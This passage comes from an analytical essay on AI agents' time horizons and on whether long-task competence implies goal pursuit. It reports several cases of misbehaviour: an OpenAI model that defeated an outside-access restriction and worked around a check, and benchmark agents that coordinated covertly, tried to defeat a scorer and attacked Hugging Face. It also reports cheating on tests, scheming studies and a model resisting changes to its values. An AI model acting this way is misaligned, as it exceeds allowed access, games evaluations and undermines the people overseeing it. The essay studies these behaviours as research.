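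p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β).

When t equals h, the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), where β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's values for Claude Opus 4.6 correspond to an h of 12 hours and a β of about 0.6, which gives an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes.

A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. Agents usually finish several times faster, partly because they take fewer actions. METR (2026) describes a horizon as the amount of *serial* human labour that an agent can replace. METR would not count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

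The people METR timed had never seen the code, so a 12-hour task is 12 hours of work for a new hire, and an experienced employee would need less time. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with complete instructions and a result a program can check. METR has found that agents do worse on messier tasks. They also do much worse when METR judges their work as a whole instead of by automatic tests.

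### From minutes to hours

The table gives 50% horizons for selected models. The first four values come from METR (2026), which introduced the current suite in January. The others come from METR's data file as of 6 October 2026, as reported in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
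| o3 | April 2025 | 2.0 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2.0–8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 2.7–10.4 hours |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 3.3–13.6 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 5.3–60.6 hours |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 3.9–11.6 hours |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5.7 hours | 3.1–12.8 hours |
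| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours | 8.5–55.1 hours |

METR reported the last result as "at least 16 hours" and warns that its suite can't reliably measure anything longer. It hasn't posted an update since 8 May 2026, so newer models such as GPT-6 Astra have no METR time horizon.

METR estimated the first four values before 3 March 2026, when it removed a penalty on large values of β from its fitting procedure. The penalty had made every curve shallower than the data justified. Removing it lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, according to METR's post on its modelling choices (METR, 2026). The value for Claude Opus 4.6 fell from about 14.5 hours to 12.

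Estimates of long horizons remain uncertain because the suite has so few long tasks. It has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human times for only five of them. Five tasks in the suite take 16 hours or more, and none takes over 30. With so little data on long tasks, failures on short ones can raise the estimate. METR calculated that if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon would have dropped from 12 hours to 9. A few failures on very easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. Leaving out the tasks that METR has published lowers the same model's horizon to about seven hours.

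The growth is much larger than these uncertainties. Even from the top of GPT-4's interval to the bottom of Mythos Preview's, the horizon grew more than seventyfold in about three years. A few hours of serial work is now feasible for agents on well-specified software tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, raised a different problem, because METR detected more cheating by it than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. In some attempts, for example, the model extracted hidden information about the tests instead of solving the task. METR (2026) calculated three horizons for it:

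- about 11.3 hours (interval 5–40 hours) if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule
- 71 hours (13–11,400 hours) without the attempts that involved cheating
- more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success.

METR considers none of these robust. It judged from other benchmark results and the long-term trend that Sol's software and research abilities were not significantly beyond those of other leading models.

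### Success at 50% and at 80%

An agent at its 50% horizon fails every other attempt, and most useful work needs better odds than that. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple rule for how the odds change with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured in human working time. If T is its 50% horizon, it completes a task of length t with probability

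0.5^(t/T).

If an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, its 50% horizon is a half-life. The closed lock works the same way, with a fixed accuracy per digit instead of per minute. An agent that completes one day's work half the time would complete two days' work a quarter of the time.

Under this rule, the 80% horizon is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322, times the 50% horizon, so a 50% horizon of 16 hours implies an 80% horizon of about five hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model when Ord wrote, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. The rule predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, which is within the margin of error.

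For newer models it predicts too much. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon of 17.4 hours implies 5.6 hours at 80%, but METR's curve gives 3.1. In February 2026 Ord concluded that the failure rate probably isn't constant. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, explains, Gus Hamilton had fitted a more general formula to METR's data, in which the probability of success is

0.5^((t/T)^k).

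When k = 1, this is the original rule. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k below 1 for every model, clustered around 0.6. The next table compares both rules with METR's 80% horizons.

| Model | 80% horizon (95% interval) | Constant failure rate | Falling rate (k = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 49 minutes (21–105) | 95 minutes | 44 minutes |
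| GPT-5.2 | 66 minutes (32–132) | 114 minutes | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 70 minutes (27–170) | 232 minutes | 109 minutes |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90 minutes (52–159) | 124 minutes | 58 minutes |
| GPT-5.4 | 54 minutes (24–109) | 110 minutes | 52 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) | 5.6 hours | 2.6 hours |

The falling rate's predictions are closer for all six models, though for Gemini 3.1 Pro the two rules have almost the same error. But this is not an independent test, since Hamilton estimated k from METR's results, and METR's 80% horizons also come from a fitted curve. METR thinks this curve is too shallow and that other reasonable curves would raise recent 80% horizons by up to 100%, which would be enough to bring several of them to about what the constant rate predicts.

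The choice between the rules matters most for tasks far beyond the horizon. On a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with a constant failure rate succeeds about once in a thousand attempts. With k = 0.6, it succeeds about 6% of the time. For people, k is about 0.37, which gives a success rate of about 20%. If the failure rate does fall during a task, agents will complete long tasks more often than the lock calculations suggest, but their success rate will still drop faster with task length than people's does.

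A failure rate could fall because agents recover from their mistakes. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), attributes the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. The rate could also fall because tasks differ in difficulty. Most attempts at hard tasks fail early, so the attempts still going after several hours are mostly at easier tasks, and the average failure rate drops even if the rate for each task is constant.

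METR's results suggest that GPT-5's success depends heavily on the particular task. METR looked at six attempts per task on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon on METR's earlier suite. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had a 50% chance of success, all six would have had the same outcome on only about 3% of tasks. Retrying the tasks that GPT-5 never solved would probably not help, just as it doesn't help the agent that keeps guessing the same wrong digits.

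### Research work under human direction

Unlike METR's agents, agents in companies often work with help. On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

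We can estimate how much a person's direction might help on a task of that length. Suppose an agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant failure rate starts a task of 24 working hours. Alone, it succeeds about 35% of the time. If a researcher checks each four hours' worth of work and sends back whatever is wrong, each stretch succeeds 84% of the time, and the agent finishes after about seven stretches instead of six. As in the example of the lock that clicks, a few reliable checks make success much more likely and add little time. OpenAI's claim is thus compatible with a horizon well short of a few days.

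eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* reports that OpenAI counted 3.1 agent workdays for every human workday. People decide what needs doing, and several agents each take on a limited piece of it. The figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, so it could be high even if every piece were short.

Agents have done worse on longer and less well-defined tasks. Taylor and Taylor (2026), in *Scaling to Long Horizons*, describe KellyBench, in which agents build statistical models and bet on a simulated year of Premier League football, with historical odds and a starting bankroll of £100,000. Every leading model they tested lost money on average. They blame the industry's concentration on coding and procedural tasks, which usually have few acceptable solutions. But betting markets are hard to beat, so a loss isn't clear evidence that an agent can't sustain a year of decisions.

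### A model that keeps working

OpenAI has also developed a general-purpose model for very long autonomous tasks. In May 2026 it announced that the model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when staff started using the model.

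One project was the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI set the task, restricted the agent's access to the outside world, and told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The agent devised a new schedule for lowering the learning rate, the setting that controls how far each training step changes the weights. Later record entries cut the number of steps from 3,030 to 2,890, and all of them cited the agent's submission.

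The model should not have made that submission. The contest's instructions were to post results on GitHub, and the model followed those instead of OpenAI's. It spent an hour looking for a way around the restriction on outside access and found one. Earlier models had given up on this step. In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem and deliberately worked around a check that had blocked its first attempt.

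OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions on long runs. It does not give a cause, but the model may lose the instruction when it summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window. Taylor and Taylor suggest using RL to train a model's summaries along with its actions, so that it learns what to keep. OpenAI reports that training its model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer runs, though it gives no figures.

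After these incidents, OpenAI suspended use of the model. It built new evaluations from the failures and added a monitor that reviews the whole run, because a series of individually acceptable steps can lead to an unacceptable outcome. In a replay of earlier cases, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated all the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access.

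### The attack on Hugging Face

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI began testing tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a message board that one agent had set up, and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. These figures come from Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, was a contractor for METR.

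Faults in the benchmark made many of the agents' tasks impossible, and the agents looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. Within hours they had a general way of producing the required answers, but they didn't submit them because they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained them. They spent several more days trying to get past this check, which, as far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not implemented. The attack grew out of this work, and the agents' main motive seems to have been to find out how the scorer worked rather than to steal solutions.

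The agents organised the work among themselves and together reached results that none could have reached alone. One agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active, and the agents that took on its assignments often passed parts of them to others. Of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random, nine had received work that traced back to it. Agents also agreed on signals for pausing or vetoing an action, and some ran experiments that put their own task at risk to get information for the rest.

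The board stored findings, so an agent that arrived late could continue from them, and it let the agents divide a large problem into smaller ones. As a result, no single agent had to carry out the whole project or keep all of it in its context. A scaffold normally does this, but here nobody had designed one for the purpose. The episode shows sustained and adaptable competence, though it was far from optimal. A motive inferred from one incident is weaker evidence of what agents aim at than laboratory tests that vary the instructions.

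The investigators had six days at OpenAI and about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, so they used AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the analysis. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report. Greenblatt (2026), summarizing the findings, adds that a highly persistent internal model accounted for most of the activity and GPT-5.6 Sol for roughly 5%.

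### What produced the competence

All these systems went through heavy RL, and their developers have mostly not disclosed how long the training tasks were. It is therefore unclear what made the systems competent at long tasks. Developers may have trained them on short tasks and relied on pretrained knowledge and planning for the rest, as the reply to the hardness argument would predict. Or they may have trained them on very many long tasks. In that case, the hardness argument would be right that long tasks have to be learned through reward, but wrong that the training required is infeasible.

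METR's January figures put the doubling time of the 50% horizon at 196 days since 2019, but at 89 days since 2024. The faster growth coincides with the spread of RL on mathematics and code, but developers were improving other things in the same years, so the timing doesn't show how much RL contributed. Ross Taylor met the same difficulty at Meta, where his team used RL to train Llama 2 models to reason before answering. The models scored higher but, unlike later reasoning models, did not learn to reconsider and backtrack. He attributes the difference to better base models, more computation for RL, and longer context windows. All three had changed by the time the later models appeared, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

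*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra's 50% time horizon is probably 15 to 40 minutes when it has to answer without a chain of thought. This is far below the hours that METR has measured for other recent models with reasoning, which suggests that written reasoning contributes a great deal. But the estimate comes from different tasks from METR's, and Astra has nearly saturated them. RL also trains models to reason in writing, so removing the chain of thought removes some of what RL taught as well as the planning.

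When METR changed its test software in January, it ran several models on the same tasks under the old and new programs, each with its own scaffold for prompting the model and giving it tools. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes under one program and 270 under the other, and the differences for the other models were also small compared with the uncertainty. METR's horizons therefore don't seem to depend much on the details of a basic scaffold, but the comparison doesn't show how a model would do with no scaffold or a much more elaborate one.

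Developers could better separate the effects of RL, pretrained knowledge, planning and the scaffold by training several copies of one base model. They could train one copy with RL only on tasks that take a person less than an hour, train another on tasks of up to a day with the same amount of computation, and test both on new day-long tasks. If the two did about equally well, RL on long tasks would not be necessary. If the first copy failed soon after the one-hour mark, pretrained knowledge and planning would not be enough to extend what it had learned to longer tasks. Applying the same RL to a weaker base model would show how much pretrained knowledge contributes. Running each copy with and without notes, retries and written reasoning would show how much the scaffold and planning contribute.

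Short of that, companies could publish how many RL attempts they ran, how long the attempts were in agent actions and in human working time, and how much each model had learned by imitating long solutions. They would also need to describe the rewards. As Taylor and Taylor explain, training can use a second model's estimate of how promising an unfinished attempt is, without waiting for the outcome. A developer could then train on week-long tasks with feedback every few minutes, which is a much easier problem than the one in the hardness argument.

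The Hugging Face incident has led METR to ask for some of this information. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May, so RL may have reinforced the habit before the attack. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether such behaviour came from particular RL runs. Investigators with enough access to answer that could also see how long the tasks in those runs were.

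## Whether this kind of competence amounts to goal pursuit

If companies published everything about how they train their agents, outsiders could work out where the competence came from. They still could not tell whether an agent that debugs a program for twelve hours is pursuing a goal. Three claims are easy to run together here:

- *Competence*: the agent completes long tasks.
- *Adaptation*: the agent chooses actions because they lead to an end, and changes them when circumstances change. This is what "goal pursuit" has meant so far.
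- *An end of its own*: the agent keeps working towards some outcome after the prompt that asked for it has gone, or when no prompt ever asked for it.

A building contractor who solves every problem on the site and goes home when the job is finished is competent and adaptable, but the goal is the client's. METR's time horizons measure competence. Evidence that an AI system adapts, or that it has goals of its own, has to come from experiments that change the situation or the instructions.

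### Keys that open nothing

In the key-and-chest game, a player following a memorised recipe will fetch the key even if the chest is already open. Psychologists make a similar distinction between habits, which are fairly insensitive to whether their result is still worth having, and goal-directed behaviour, which depends on the outcome (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*).

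Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran a test of this kind on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. The model had to reach a goal square in a grid it could see in full. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in all 100 attempts.

The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of attempts. About 3% of its moves were not the best available, and three-quarters of these went towards the key, compared with the roughly half expected by chance. In other grids, two equally short routes led to the goal, one of which had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key 67% of the time.

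The behaviour was therefore mostly adaptation, with a little habit. The habit probably comes from pretraining, since keys in stories and games nearly always matter. Pretrained knowledge saves an agent from searching at random, but it can also lead the agent towards things that only look useful.

A memorised route can't explain the successes, because performance did not measurably change when Arghal and colleagues mirrored or rotated the grids, or swapped the start and the goal. They could also decode a rough map of the grid and a plan of several moves from the model's internal activations. The model adapted its route without any reward in these grids, although RL on other tasks may have helped. This counts against the first premise of the hardness argument. However, the routes were short and the grids were fully visible. The researchers avoided partly hidden grids because even frontier models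 did poorly on them, often backtracking needlessly.

### Ability and effort

An agent may fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities for a given goal, and they measure it by

GD = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the agent's abilities − random result).

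An agent scores 1 if it does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly, and 0 if it acts at random. In one task, the agent had to build the tallest two-block tower it could from blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. Towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm. If an agent's measuring skill would allow it to average 17.4 cm but it averages 16.6 cm, its score is (16.6 − 15)/(17.4 − 15), or about 0.67.

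To estimate the best possible result, the researchers tested each ability separately. The agent could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error of about a tenth of the block's height. Averaging 16 readings of a 10 cm block reduces the typical error from 1 cm to 0.25 cm. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task.

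When asked to build two towers of equal height, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once. Four of the readings were within 1.7 cm of one another, too close to tell the blocks apart reliably. The model wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but it didn't take them and built a poor pair of towers.

None of the eight models was fully goal-directed on every task, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, and mostly kept that order in a separate test of how persistently they rebuilt a falling tower. Goal-directedness also differed from skill. GPT-4o was excellent at building a configuration it was given, but no better than the others when it also had to choose the configuration. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat, but the model still fell well short of what its abilities allowed.

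These models did not always put the same effort into a whole task, even when they did its parts well. That gives some support to the hardness argument's conclusion, though for a reason unrelated to the number of trials. However, the newest model tested dates from early 2025, and the researchers left out reasoning models, which kept inventing the environment's replies. OpenAI's long-running model instead put in too much effort, spending an hour looking for a way around a restriction.

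The measure also covers only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained models to keep answers short and finish promptly. A model that stops measuring early may be acting on that training, much as a person balances a task against saving energy.

### Holding on to a goal

A long task also requires an agent to keep the same goal throughout. *Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from its original goal over time. The survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026) distinguishes it from compounding error, in which the agent's actions become less accurate but still serve the same goal.

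Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. The prompt told the agent either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in, and no stock served both goals. The agent then came under pressure to pursue the other goal through news articles and emails from colleagues, none of which ordered it to change. The drift score was the fall in the share of the budget that went to stocks serving the original goal, compared with a run without pressure. A fall from 80% to 60% gave a score of 0.2.

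When the prompt simply stated the goal, agents told to maximise profit had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and those told to minimise emissions scored between 0.25 and 0.37. A prompt that called the goal the agent's "one and only goal" nearly eliminated the drift.

Agents had more trouble changing course. In another test, the prompt told them to pursue profit for a while as a means to reducing emissions, then switch to reducing emissions directly. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps of pursuing profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks after the switch in 240 runs, some with more than 90,000 tokens of earlier work. Agents were more likely to keep wrong stocks they already held than to buy more.

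When Arike and colleagues replaced the earlier work with filler text of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the prompt was not the main cause. When they instead replaced the agent's earlier replies with meaningless sentences, the drift grew with the number of such replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their past behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

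The third explanation was that some models are better at reminding themselves of the original goal while they pursue the temporary one. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet continue from each other's records. GPT-4o mini drifted less after Claude's record than after its own. Claude sometimes invested wrongly after GPT-4o mini's record, which it had never done after its own. These results give the explanation limited support, because most of the differences were not statistically significant and a large gap between the two models remained in both cases.

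Newer models did much better in the same simulation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) found essentially no drift over 30 steps under pressure in any of the newer models they tested, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B. They then gave each model the record of a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted, and had the model continue that run for ten steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning went on drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal in the prompt. Some other models identified the right goal but did not fully carry it out.

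These results concern competence and adaptation. An agent that copies the behaviour in its record has not acquired a goal of its own, since a different record would have produced different behaviour. The improvement between the two studies also gives us less reason to take comfort in agents losing track of their goals before they can do much. Menon and colleagues note that agents that resist goal drift could be more dangerous, because difficulty in keeping to a goal currently limits deception and manipulation by agents.

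*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that testers have no general criterion for what counts as drift. A commander would want an agent to change its priorities when new intelligence arrives, but not to start working from a misreading of the order, and both look like a change of subgoals from outside.

### Unwanted means to a given end

An agent that adapts its means to an end may choose means that nobody wanted. In 2024 experiments cited by Arike and colleagues, Meinke and colleagues gave frontier models a strong goal in the prompt. Some models pursued it covertly and hid their objectives and abilities. This behavior is evidence that models can adapt their means to a goal, and it matters for safety even if they have no goal once the conversation ends.

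Arike and colleagues also cite Greenblatt and colleagues, who in the same year observed Claude 3 Opus sometimes trying to prevent changes to its values, although no prompt had told it to. This bears more directly on whether a model can have a goal of its own, but Arike and colleagues treat it as raising that possibility without settling it.

If such behaviour came mainly from RL, the cost of RL would still limit it. He et al. (2025) created 76 questions to test whether models trained by RL are more likely to pursue instrumental goals, such as avoiding shutdown, than models tuned on human feedback. Finished models usually differ in many other ways, so it helps to follow one model through its training. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) used the same questions on 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model with published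 intermediate versions.

In one question, the model helps organise a climate conference that sceptics may disrupt, and must describe its plans, including steps people may not notice. GPT-4o judged whether each answer contained the unwanted kind of reasoning, and a second model checked its judgements.

| Stage of training | Answers with instrumental reasoning (of 76) | Agreement between the judges |
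|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on examples | 19 | 75% |
| After preference tuning | 29 | 64% |
| RL, step 200 | 35 | 55% |
| RL, step 800 | 17 | 78% |
| End of RL | 9 | 88% |

Alparslan and colleagues describe an early rise and a later fall. Most of the rise came before RL, during preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses. The further rise from 29 to 35 is within the margin of error, and the two judges agreed little better than chance at the peak. The fall from 29 to 9 during RL is much clearer. The count also fell for a larger model from the same family, from 27 answers after fine-tuning to 17 at the end of RL.

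In this family, RL did not increase instrumental reasoning overall. The training rewarded checkable answers in areas such as mathematics and code, where acquiring resources or avoiding shutdown brings no advantage, so the result may not carry over to RL on long tasks in an open environment. The researchers also cut answers off at 1,024 tokens, which may have hidden the end of longer ones. And a model that describes fewer instrumental plans may only have become less likely to write them down, not less likely to form them.

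The first version tested had already been fine-tuned on examples. Its 19 answers show that instrumental reasoning can appear before any RL, but the base model was not tested, so it is unclear how much of that reasoning came from pretraining.

### A plan from a text predictor

Some writers argue that the hardness results would offer little reassurance even if language models had no goals. Veedrac's LessWrong essay *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* describes a fictional language model whose developer has carefully avoided building an agent. The model only predicts text. It has no aims and no memory between queries, and it can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thought at a time.

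The developer asks how to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. When asked for a better way, the model writes a short program that prompts it for a list of ideas, prompts it again for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The developer in the story doesn't run the program, but Veedrac imagines what could have happened otherwise. The program might have crashed or ordered far too many paperclips. Or a response to one of the queries might have identified that the parts were badly coordinated and suggested a way to keep track of them. The programs could then have improved one another until they formed a capable system working towards more paperclips.

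The model in the story writes the program without aiming at the outcome. Developers trained it to give good answers, and a program that acts is a good answer to the question. On this view, the danger comes from searching for effective answers, because some of those answers are agents.

Veedrac argues that the conclusion does not follow from the premises. Even if RL from scratch is the only way to train a network with long-term goals, running a network without such goals inside a program that has them could still produce long-term pursuit. Part of what the story describes has since become routine in scaffolds, and in the Hugging Face incident agents built their own means of coordination.

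Veedrac's *optimality is the tiger and agents are its teeth* argues through a story, which can't show how likely its steps are. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy complained that it starts from an intuition and presents an elaboration of it as an argument. The commenter also thought it clearly false, on any reasonable definitions, that agency is independent of optimisation power. The escalation in the story requires many pieces of code to work in an environment the model has never seen, and Veedrac concedes that nothing trained the model to give answers so much better than its training text. Whether it can do so anyway is an empirical question about coverage and planning, and the story depends on assuming that it can.

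### Retargetability in place of optimality

Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that, in certain environments, most reward functions have an optimal policy that keeps the agent alive and its options open. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) showed that optimality is not needed, which matters for real systems because learning an optimal policy can take exponentially many trials.

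A simplified game of Pac-Man illustrates this. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach a cherry or an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two of them, and going right is best in the other four, because more outcomes lie that way.

The general theorem replaces the values with any setting θ of a decision procedure, such as a reward function given to a training algorithm. Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let f(A | θ) be the probability that the procedure brings about an outcome in A. The procedure is *n-retargetable* from A to B if, for every θ that favours A, there are n ways of rearranging θ that each make it favour B. The rearranged settings must be allowed, and two different rearrangements or starting points must never produce the same one. Then, among all the rearrangements of any θ,

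(number that favour B) ≥ n × (number that favour A).

The proof works by counting. Each setting that favours A is matched with n settings that favour B (two in the Pac-Man example), and no two settings that favour A share a match. If B contains the outcomes an agent can reach only by surviving or gaining resources, then most settings favour surviving or gaining resources.

The procedure does not have to be good at maximising anything to satisfy the condition. Picking an outcome at random is enough, and so is a simple learner that tries actions and keeps the one with the highest estimated reward, but a procedure that always does the same thing does not satisfy it.

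Competence still matters, however. Turner and Tadepalli note that in Montezuma's Revenge, the game that Richards recalled, the early deep RL algorithm DQN never learns to leave the first room, whatever the reward. An algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword as well as the first room's key. It learns to stay in the first room if the key is worth more, and to leave if the two values are swapped. They expect better algorithms to be more retargetable, and say that RL agents are not dangerous at present because they "cannot learn such complex action sequences *at all*".

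In 2022, that meant accepting that the hardness argument's second premise was true at the time. The theorem removes the protection that optimality seemed to provide, but not any protection that comes from a lack of competence. Pretraining and in-context planning would remove that protection too if they supply the competence.

Much more is needed to get from the theorem to a forecast. The theorem counts every rearrangement of a reward function equally, including rewards for arbitrary arrangements of pixels, while developers choose rewards for a purpose. It also concerns what a training process tends to produce across many possible rewards, so it does not establish that any one trained model seeks power. Turner and Tadepalli call it speculation that different rewards would give a trained agent different internal goals. They also did not see how to apply the result to infinite environments that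 an agent observes only in part, which roughly describes the real world.

Turner later wrote that he considers the focus on optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, though he thinks the retargetability result has a better chance of applying to realistic agents. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad criticises the use of such theorems, including the 2022 one, to support claims of existential risk. Alparslan and colleagues summarise a related point by the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, that agents with different goals may also pursue different intermediate ends.

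### Goals and world models

Richens and colleagues prove in *General agents contain world models* (2025) that any sufficiently capable and general goal-directed agent must have learned a model of its environment, and that its policy contains that model.

An invented example shows why one might expect this. A chest has a stiff lid that opens on some fraction of tries. An agent must choose between two goals: opening the lid at least seven times in ten tries, or opening it fewer than seven times. If the agent reliably picks the easier goal, its choice shows whether it expects the lid to open more or less than about 70% of the time. An observer can narrow down the agent's estimate by varying the numbers. If the agent chooses well across many such goals, the observer can reconstruct how it expects the environment to behave.

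An agent this general can't be following a memorised procedure, so the theorem links broad competence to the knowledge that adaptation needs. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that observe only part of their environment and to environments that involve chance. But having a world model is different from having a goal, just as a weather service has an excellent model of the atmosphere without trying to change the weather.

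The theorem partly supports the hardness argument and partly weakens it. Richens and colleagues conclude that developers of general AI can't avoid the problem of modelling the world, so the difficulty of learning such a model remains. But the theorem does not imply that an agent must learn its model through reward. An agent can learn part of it from text, recorded video, or practice at predicting how the environment will respond, as in ALFWorld.

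### Where some reassurance may remain

Imitation may limit skill to roughly the human level, which is one reason for comfort. In a 2025 position paper, *General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining*, Han, Pari and colleagues argued that pretraining on text ties reasoning too closely to the material a model has read. The models they tested had trouble with simple algorithms in obscure programming languages. They proposed using RL from the start, on artificial tasks, to teach systems to reason. If they are right, the first premise holds for the most capable systems, which would again need the many samples that learning from reward requires.

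The reply is that imitation only has to provide a starting point. AlphaGo began by imitating human games and, after RL, beat the world's best players. Best-of-N sampling can also produce better results than a model's typical attempt wherever a program can recognise success. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture suggests that a system built on human text can reach results that people had not reached. Even a system limited to human-level ability could still be a concern, since it can run as thousands of copies.

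Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard textbook on RL, raised a more basic objection in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He argued that language models mimic people and have no goals in any substantial sense, because predicting the next token does not change the world. Everitt and colleagues support a similar view by citing a 2023 study in which models did not aim at any outcome of their own in a conversation.

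Sutton's point fits base models best. Its implications are less clear for models that developers have also trained with RL, because that training rewards outcomes. Imitation can also teach a model to pursue goals. Lampinen and colleagues, for example, trained a network that learned from recordings alone to experiment in pursuit of an assigned goal. Because the goal was assigned, this result is compatible with Sutton's claim that the network has no goal of its own.

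Human text also contains human norms, so a model that learns how people run a company may also learn that they shouldn't cheat their customers. Results from the fund simulation hint at this. Agents drifted further from a profit goal under environmental pressure than from an environmental goal under pressure to make a profit, and messages worked best when they appealed to helpfulness or to avoiding harm. Arike and colleagues caution that this difference in drift may come from the wording of the messages. They attribute the effect of such appeals to later training in helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, so pretraining may have contributed little to it.

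However, people also write about deceit and the pursuit of power, and pretraining teaches these too. A firmly held norm can also become a goal that persists beyond the prompt, as when Claude 3 Opus tried to protect its values from modification. This consideration concerns what kind of goal pursuit would follow if the premises about sample cost were false, not whether they are false.

Rewriting a prompt changes the goal it set in some models but not all, so the option of rewriting it is only partly reassuring. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instruction to demand low emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it reasoned first. Without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. The original instruction was gone, but the record of earlier actions still reflected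 the old goal. The researchers could not tell whether these models had overlooked the new instruction or chosen the old goal over it.

Where steering works, what the agent does depends on who writes the prompt. Steering is also a form of retargetability, with the prompt in the role of θ. We would therefore expect from the theorem that, for many goals, resources and continued operation will be useful to an agent that competently pursues whatever goal it receives. This follows only if the goals people set resemble the ones the theorem counts, and most ordinary requests end long before extra resources would help.

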